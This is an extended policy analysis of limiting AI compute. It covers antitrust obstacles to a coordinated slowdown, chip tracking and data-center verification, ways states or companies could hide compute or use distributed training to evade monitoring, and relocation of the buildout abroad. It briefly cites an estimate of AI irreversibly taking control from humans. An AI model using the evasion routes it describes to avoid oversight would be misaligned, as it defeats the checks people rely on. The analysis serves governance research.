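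*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, will try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) dates the delay from November to January.

None of these steps limits how many chips a company buys or how many data centers it builds. The letter asks for tools, the accord concerns internal controls, and a waiting period restricts what a new model may do but leaves the chips free for other work. The pre-training delay postpones one large use of compute, but Anthropic can run experiments on the same chips in the meantime. Anthropic kept spending heavily on compute in the quarter when Amodei called for a slowdown.

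The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results of its model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

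In the model, the six-week training delay slows AI progress by only two or three days because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that hardly changes when anyone reaches a given capability. Lifland's estimates are uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the legal waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He would prefer a cap on R&D compute and a pause as soon as possible, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

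### Why the law is suspicious

The payoff table fits a cartel as well as a safety agreement. Two companies that build less can charge more for scarce computing capacity, and higher profits alone could make joint restraint worth 3 instead of 2. Under competition law, what rivals have agreed to do therefore matters more than their reasons.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, concludes that a court could put a coordinated pause in that category. Companies that lost such a case would owe their customers three times the damage, and the Justice Department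 can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes.

Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good, and a court could not decide otherwise for one industry. Felstead sees some room to distinguish frontier AI from that case, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to go through years of litigation to learn whether courts accept that distinction.

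The government has also treated a joint delay of new technology as a violation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed to share patents and to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted, so that none could gain by moving first. The companies settled the same year without admitting guilt and promised to stop. Because no court ruled on the claims, the case is a weak precedent. Defenders of an AI slowdown can also point out that the carmakers' delay left the air dirtier, while theirs is meant to protect the public, but a judge would still recognise that both involve competitors agreeing to hold back technology.

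European law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a cap on data centers could do all four. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

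However, Article 101 allows restrictions that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Around 2000, the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines. It could estimate how much electricity buyers would save. Companies that wanted to build fewer data centers would have to show that consumers would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, and that benefit is much harder to measure.

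### Regulators and a lawsuit respond

By June 2026, before the September essay appeared, the US Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several commenters asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. In March, Felstead had proposed in Lawfare that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

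The reaction to a joint slowdown was much cooler. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Godoy (2026) described the remark in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

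Private plaintiffs have sued without waiting for the agencies. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Public praise for another chief executive's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the companies are still expanding quickly. But the suit came nine days after the essay, which shows how soon even talk of coordination can bring legal costs.

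### A gigawatt cap, route by route

Suppose four frontier developers each agree to add no more than one gigawatt of IT power per year for two years. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per company per year. An outside auditor inspects their sites, and any company that exceeds its limit pays the others a penalty.

| Route | Who has to act | Does it protect the cap? |
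|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | Each company alone | Yes, but only if there is no agreement |
| Safety standard | A standards body | Probably not |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Only partly, and the department would probably refuse |
| Defense Production Act | President and Attorney General | Possibly, within the United States |
| New exemption | Congress | Yes, within the United States |
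| Binding regulation | Congress | Yes, because no agreement is needed |

Each of the four companies may lawfully decide on its own to add only a gigawatt. Anthropic's training delay is a similar unilateral decision. But the other three gain by building more, so Anthropic itself expects little from acting alone. Amodei argues that companies nonetheless copy each other's good practices, because employees and customers reward them. The White House accord gives this some support, since it called for outside evaluators less than three weeks after Anthropic promised to admit them, but admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a data center.

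A company could also announce that it will stay below one gigawatt if its rivals do the same. That is riskier, because a court might treat the announcement as an offer and the rivals' matching decisions as acceptance. The risk grows as companies make firmer commitments to each other. Under an AI pause scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. Felstead finds little risk if each company decides for itself, a moderate risk if each has a separate contract with the same auditor, and a high risk if they sign a joint agreement. An auditor and a penalty would make the gigawatt cap credible, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

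Companies have more freedom to write safety standards together than to agree to build less. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, and US law also shields registered joint research from triple damages. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests. A standard could set out how to protect a large data center against theft or how to test a model before training continues. Demanding requirements might slow construction a little. But a rule that no member may add more than a gigawatt is a production quota, even if the members call it a safety standard. The protection for joint research also does not cover promises to do less research elsewhere.

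The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recommend this route for safety cooperation, because agencies can revise their advice more easily than Congress can amend a law. The route suits shared tests or incident reports much better than a cap on capacity. The department is unlikely to approve an agreement that courts might condemn as illegal per se. Even with a favorable letter, state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and the department could change its mind.

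The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies to deal with a threat to national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and officials supervise the meetings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used section 708 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment. The Act exists mainly to increase supply, so an agreement to build less would stretch its purpose. A president might still argue that uncontrolled AI threatens national defense, but the current administration has shown no interest in doing so.

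Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for AI. At one stage in 2026, senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption would have to cover limits on capacity explicitly to protect the gigawatt cap. To prevent abuse, it should exclude agreements on prices and customers, expire after a fixed time and require public supervision. Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write one. One cited the long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. An American exemption also would not apply in Europe, where the four companies have many customers.

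Felstead considers binding regulation the cleanest solution. If a law limited every developer to one new gigawatt a year, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. They could no longer gain by building more, and the law would also bind domestic rivals that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. Companies may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint petitions to the government. The July letter and Amodei's proposed legislation both rely on this protection, which doesn't cover a private agreement to build less while Congress decides.

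The waiting period Amodei wants would probably be easier to defend as a private agreement than the gigawatt cap, although neither is safe. A cap reduces what customers can buy within a year or two and may raise prices. A waiting period delays only future products, so a court would find it harder to identify an immediate loss. The court could still find that the companies had suppressed competition to innovate, as the Justice Department alleged against the carmakers.

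### Would restraint protect the leaders?

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping its own regulation to serve itself. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge and predicts that stricter rules will entrench Anthropic. The suspicion crosses party lines. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they want real government leadership on AI safety.

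Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but finds that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and it asked the government to require practices it had already adopted. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. They will want jobs at the company if they earn much less than its engineers, and they will have a reason to please it if its backers pay them well. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government sends them there and can impose heavy fines.

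Amodei's November proposals answer part of this criticism. He does not ask Congress to override stricter state laws or to limit lawsuits, as a company would if it wanted a weak federal law to protect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz supports both positions but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. Amodei's proposals would also give the government, rather than the companies, the power to block a model.

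Supporters of pacing add that slowing only the most capable models sets the leading companies back most and helps their challengers, including those that release their models for anyone to download. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, gives its rivals six weeks to catch up.

For a limit on the buildout, the answer depends on how the rule divides new capacity. Suppose that a leader has 3 gigawatts and a challenger has 0.5, and that both would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year:

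| After two years | Leader | Challenger | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.8 GW | 3.1 GW | 6 to 1 |
| Each may add 1 GW a year | 5 GW | 2.5 GW | 2 to 1 |
| Each may grow 20% a year | 4.3 GW | 0.7 GW | 6 to 1 |

Equal additions shrink the leader's advantage, while equal percentages preserve it and leave the challenger with less than a quarter of the capacity it would have had. The leader would prefer percentages, and the companies would have to bargain over the formula, much as oil producers bargain over OPEC's quotas. Even with equal additions, scarcity would raise the value of existing data centers, as under a moratorium, so the leader might earn more from its 5 gigawatts than the smaller figure suggests. A start-up with no data centers would do worst under a percentage rule, because a 20% increase on zero capacity would not allow it to build anything.

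## How could compliance be checked?

A company or country has little reason to obey a limit on compute if it suspects its rivals are cheating without being caught. Checking compliance involves four tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, confirming what declared data centers do, and detecting undeclared work. Governments could start tracking chips with methods they already have, but proving to a rival state what those chips compute requires technology that is still unfinished.

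### Finding existing chips

Chips leave a trail of invoices, leases and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the remaining 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

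If those million chips performed like H100s and one owner ran them together at 40% utilisation, they could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, seven times as much as Grok 4's training took. Most of them probably belong to many small buyers with no reason to conceal them. But a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold of the strictest proposed ban, in about a month, so enforcing a cap that low requires counting nearly every chip.

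Knowing who owns the chips also isn't enough to locate them. Epoch AI's map of data centers covers 15% of the chips, though it was meant to show only large sites. A government could fill most of the gap by requiring owners to register their chips and checking the registrations against sellers' records. This is harder between countries. Barnett warns that states may refuse to declare chips in military data centers.

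### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

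Inspectors at a few dozen plants could record each chip when it is made and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data center. They could also compare deliveries of memory with the number of finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking technically sufficient today, partly because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. But China makes its own AI chips, so a worldwide count would need its cooperation.

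A register that covered only new chips would soon include most of the world's compute. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the register would cover 62% of it after one year and 85% after two. A cap that slowed construction would make coverage rise more slowly, though it would still rise as old, unregistered chips wore out.

A chip could help confirm its location after it is sold. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

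The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way of checking where exported chips are, such as location signals, inspections or statements from companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

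In November, negotiators were considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defense act. Rehman (2026), a non-lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to require location checks. That version also calls for "periodic" inspections, which the owner might be able to predict. The bill aims to stop smuggling, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centers, where most frontier training happens. A location check also can't show what a chip is computing.

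### Confirming what declared sites do

Human inspection is the most readily available method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could similarly work inside an AI company, reading code, interviewing staff and examining records of what the chips did. The voluntary White House accord already calls for independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

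Auditors can't watch every chip, so several groups are developing devices to help them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three kinds:

- **Sensors** measure a data center's power use and other physical signals. Auditors estimate how much computation the site performed and check whether its declared work adds up to that total. Engineers could add sensors to existing sites.
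- **Network taps** copy the data that chips exchange, so that auditors can compare it with the declared work. Simple versions could fit existing hardware, but the strongest need new equipment around the chips.
- **Security features in the chips** could keep a trustworthy log of their activity. They would reveal the most, but the owner might have to replace chips that lack secure versions.

A power meter's margin of error matters a great deal under a low cap. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 of them. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days but would need 16 years to perform 10²⁷.

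Auditors could narrow the margin by rerunning a random sample of the declared work on computers they trust. If a fraction f of the entries in a log is false, the chance of finding at least one in n samples is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries in an operator's log of chip activity are false, checking 300 random entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling also needs sensors or taps, because the log must cover everything the chips did.

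Rerunning AI work to check it has been difficult because chips can produce slightly different results from the same inputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes research by Naci Cankaya that removes much of this problem for inference. If auditors know the details of the original hardware and software, they can reproduce the original outputs exactly, even on different hardware. In another project, Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that records digital fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a site. Auditors can later ask the operator to resend some of the data and check that the fingerprints match, without reading the rest.

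These are research results, and none of the devices is ready to settle a dispute between hostile governments. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group. Baker and colleagues expect that states could defeat the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether checks built into hardware can work between states. Optimistic experts thought such checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought them impossible.

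### Detecting undeclared work

Satellites can find large data centers without the host country's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Utilities can use power records to give investigators a list of places to visit, but the investigators still have to go there to find out which are data centers. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the list would include 10,000 to 30,000 data centers and vast numbers of ordinary businesses.

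Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could match Grok 4's training run in about five months. Their estimates use only public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

People may be more likely than satellites to expose a secret project. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An international agreement could offer whistleblowers similar rewards and asylum for their families.

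The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 87% with 200 participants and 18% with 20. Automation could make whistleblowing less effective, because a laboratory whose AI agents do most of the research has fewer employees who might report it.

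A tip also has to lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power.

### Training spread over many sites

Limits on clusters rely on the assumption that large training runs need large clusters. Training spread over many small sites weakens that assumption. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a big company that links several of its own data centers from a community that pools computers over the internet. Regulators can handle the company fairly easily by counting its linked sites together, since each is large enough to find, but the community's computers are much harder to find.

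Training runs that pool chips over the internet are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so catching up would take at least five years even if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the technical obstacles can be overcome but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

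At its speed in late 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found would need about 35 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only 13 days to reach 10²⁴. It is therefore a much smaller concern for a cap near the frontier than for a low one.

Others are more worried that developers could avoid monitoring through distributed training. MIRI summarizes Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, as finding that this would be expensive, but not prohibitively so for someone determined to build frontier AI. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators' ability to detect frontier training could erode within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks governing AI through compute would require unrealistic control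 over all distributed computing.

### Checking limits on research

The strictest proposals also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise make any compute cap obsolete. Such limits are harder to check than limits on training. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

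Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight look for secret projects, 12 monitor known organizations, five check how declared chips are used, and three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblower programs, interviews and signed statements from employees could begin quickly. At known laboratories, Scher favors AI systems that scan code and research documents and alert a human inspector only when they find a possible violation. Such systems would protect trade secrets better than human readers would, but inspectors would need to know that the AI sees all the code and can't be fooled.

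One of the most useful measures is to check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Someone who invented a better method in secret could not use it on a big monitored cluster without revealing it, so secret research would be less valuable. These checks would not address training in secret data centers, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Improvements in data would also be difficult to police, since regulators would first have to define them.

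Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Surveillance of scientists also has serious drawbacks, and Scher warns that governments could abuse it to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### Domestic rules and rival states

Compliance is much easier to check when a government regulates its own companies, because it can demand invoices, payrolls and cloud records, and prosecute executives who lie. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify an authority before a large training run, and cloud companies check the notification before renting out the chips. The board considers this technically feasible.

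Penalties can make up for imperfect detection. To deter a company, a fine has to exceed the profit from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If an illegal training run would earn $1 billion and investigators would detect it half the time, the fine must exceed $2 billion. New York's maximum fine of $3 million for breaking its transparency rules is far too small to deter such a run, but a government could also revoke a licence or imprison executives.

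No court can reliably punish a rival state, and the government responsible for enforcement may be the one cheating. Each side therefore needs strong evidence of its own but fears that inspectors will steal models or military secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could make more cooperation possible between the two countries.

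| Method | Within one country | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' records | Ready | Ready for new chips if every producing country cooperates |
| Satellites and power data | Ready for large sites | Satellites ready; power data needs local cooperation |
| Inspectors and auditors | Ready | Ready once both sides grant access |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | Ready, but riskier for the whistleblower |
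| Location checks | Probably feasible soon | Need strong protection against tampering |
| Sensors and network taps | Early versions could help auditors | Need devices that both sides trust |
| Workload logs built into chips | Partly available | Years away, if they work at all |

### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks countries' records of nuclear material against its own measurements, and uses seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. Chips suit this kind of accounting in some ways, since they come from a few factories and inspectors can count them. A hidden stockpile of chips would also become obsolete within years, while plutonium remains usable for millennia.

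The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better engineering has not changed that figure much. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by at least a factor of three a year on common estimates. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell threefold each year, it would drop from 8 kilograms to about 100 grams in four years, and nuclear inspectors would have to search for ever smaller amounts.

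Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. A trained model is also software, so it is easy to copy. Barnett notes that the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small drive, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Nuclear history also shows the danger of checking only declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. Barnett cites a more encouraging precedent, the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But those inspectors mostly counted missiles, bombers and warheads, and did not have to work out what a computer was doing.

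### How governments could lose the option

Barnett analysed 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. The table groups them by how hard they would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | – | Losing track of existing chips or new production | Defeated monitoring devices |
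| **Training limits** | Better methods; new kinds of AI | Distributed training; failed limits on research | – |
| **Dangerous models** | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that operates on its own | – | – |
| **Politics** | – | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Several of these problems make others worse. For example, if governments lose track of chips, distributed training becomes more dangerous because it can use more unmonitored hardware. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can automate enough AI research to produce a catastrophic successor, and controlling such a model would require monitoring inference as well as training.

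Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, fund better monitoring technology, and require developers to report their models' capabilities. Barnett also recommends that the United States and China start exchanging information. None of this would stop AI development now, and Barnett considers the drawbacks relatively small, but some would fall on particular groups. For example, Barnett would steer small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud, which would strengthen the largest cloud companies.

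The recommendations would also do more to preserve control of hardware than to prevent the changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. AI methods will keep improving while governments build their registers. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. AI already helps build its successors, so AI that can automate research may arrive before verification hardware, which even optimists thought was two years away.

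## Would the buildout move to other countries?

A limit on compute applies only where the government that made it has power, even if every company covered by it obeys. The restrained companies may build their data centers in other countries, or rivals outside the rules may catch up with them. A government can do a lot to restrict what its own companies build abroad, because its laws can still apply to them there. It can slow a foreign rival only by denying it chips and methods, or by reaching an agreement with the rival's government.

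### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

In 2019, when data centers were using about 7% of its electricity, Singapore stopped allowing new ones. It lifted the pause in January 2022 but kept rationing new capacity. A pilot scheme awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators in 2023, a small addition to the 1.4 gigawatts the country already had.

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By mid-2024 industry trackers counted about 1,600 megawatts there, 20 times the capacity in Singapore's pilot, but that total included sites that were under construction or only planned.

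The pause explains only part of this growth. Most of it came after Singapore formally lifted the pause and ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for capacity. Johor also had cheap land, spare electricity, tax incentives and short cable routes to customers in Singapore. Chinese companies could also rent American chips there that they could not buy at home. Johor would probably have boomed anyway, though some projects must have gone there only because of Singapore's rationing.

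Johor's welcome also had limits. By late 2024 the state was rejecting nearly 30% of applications, mainly to protect its water and electricity supplies.

The case suggests that a small place with a cheap neighbor can't do much on its own to slow the buildout. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where most of the world's new AI compute goes. Johor's entire pipeline in 2024, built and unbuilt, was not much bigger than Colossus 2 is today.

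### Could American companies build abroad instead?

American companies already have large projects overseas. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and their partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi on a campus meant to reach five gigawatts. Later that year xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain, and Google announced a $15 billion data center hub in southern India.

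A year-long American ban on new capacity would cause the full seven-month delay only if nothing moved abroad. If companies built half of the blocked capacity in other countries within that year, the delay would shrink to about three months. If they built three-quarters of it, the delay would be about six weeks.

Moving that much computing capacity so quickly would be hard. The first phase of Stargate UAE was to supply 200 megawatts in 2026, about a sixth of Colossus 2's power. A sudden American ban would cause shortages, because every large builder would be looking for sites, transformers and power plants in the same few countries at once. These shortages would matter less over several years, so more of the buildout would move abroad under a long moratorium than under a short one.

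Training is technically the easiest work to move, because no customer is waiting for the output and the site can be far from any city, but security is a stronger reason to keep it at home. A developer that trains its best model abroad has to protect it from the host government as well as from thieves, and a war could close the site. The Gulf is risky in this respect. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, they were still discussing how to restore normal oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

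The design of a limit also affects how much of the buildout moves abroad. A construction ban or an electricity tax applies to a place, so a company can avoid it by building elsewhere. A cap on a developer's total R&D compute could count its chips in Abu Dhabi as well as those in Texas, because Congress can regulate what American companies do abroad. To escape such a cap, a developer would have to move its headquarters, its ownership and probably much of its staff, which is far harder than leasing a data center in Malaysia.

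### Export licences as a way to contain relocation

The United States could also stop the chips from leaving. Its export controls cover many chips made in other countries, such as Nvidia's, if their production relies on American technology. To enforce a domestic limit, the government could refuse export licences to companies trying to avoid it. The export clause in the Sanders bill would go further and ban most such exports.

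A domestic limit without export controls could speed up the buildout elsewhere. If American companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would still want to sell what they could make, and foreign buyers would get more chips at lower prices.

The current rules have a different purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. It also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

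But in the five newly listed countries, the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A large American cloud company could therefore still equip a data center in Johor without a licence. The rule is meant to keep chips away from Chinese companies, and it does almost nothing to keep American companies from building abroad. To limit relocation, the government would have to remove the exemption. The exporters' reports could help, since they would show where American companies had sent their chips.

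Domestic restraint and export controls can appeal to the same politicians. Senator Elizabeth Warren told a hearing on 3 December that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and attacked Nvidia's sales to China in the same speech (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### How long could the United States slow down?

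Export controls can slow a foreign rival but can't stop it. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American developers were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted frontier development.

The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American laboratories discovered. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy and would have to find more improvements themselves.

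A simple model shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose the American lead is six months at China's normal pace. For China to take 12 months to close it after the United States halts, China's progress would have to fall to half that pace. The right-hand column of the table also assumes that a partial American slowdown reduces China's gains from copying proportionally.

| American pace | Months until China draws level, if copying doesn't matter | Months until China draws level, if China depends on copying for half its pace |
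|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 | 12 |
| Half the normal pace | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarters of the normal pace | 24 | 48 |

In the right-hand column, the United States gives up 12 months of progress in every case before China draws level. It could halt for a year or move at half speed for two years. Copying therefore doubles the limit on US delay but doesn't remove it.

The starting figure may be too high. Raschka calculated a three-month lead for public models. With that lead and the same dependence on copying, the total delay would be six months, though American laboratories' real lead may be longer because of their unreleased models.

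The model also leaves out ways a slowdown might help China. Under the AI Futures Project's quota, Chinese developers could keep copying the outputs of existing American models and could read the published safety research, including any parts that improve capability. China could also respond to an American slowdown by spending more.

The AI Futures Project thinks a year would be worth having. It gives an example with invented numbers that it considers reasonable. In the example, going at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans, and limits based on assessed risk reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Other people would choose very different numbers, and the benefit depends on whether companies use the time well.

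It also argues that racing may not protect the lead. American companies can't yet defend their models against a determined foreign government, so China might steal a dangerous model soon after an American company trained it. If the United States slowed capability research while rapidly improving security, it could end up with a longer lead by the time AI surpassed humans. The project acknowledges that slowing early would otherwise tend to shrink the lead and leave less time to slow down later.

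### The case that restraint hands China the lead

Amodei wants frontier development to go more slowly but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many American politicians are even less open to restraint. According to Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the banking committee, said in opening the December hearing that "sitting this race out is not an option".

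This argument becomes stronger as AI does more of the research. If AI rapidly improves its successors, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability, and a country that gave up its lead just before that point might never recover it. Rapid improvement would also make racing more dangerous, because the most powerful systems would arrive with the least time for testing. People who mainly fear Chinese dominance and people who mainly fear losing control of AI can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

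The AI Futures Project responds to the first group that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. Whether that would work depends on the kind of restraint. Under a quota on R&D compute, a developer would still have its chips and could move them back to research within days. After a construction moratorium, it would have to build the missing data centers first, and a large one can take longer to build than the year China might need to catch up. Someone worried about China should therefore prefer limiting how companies use chips over limiting how many data centers they build.

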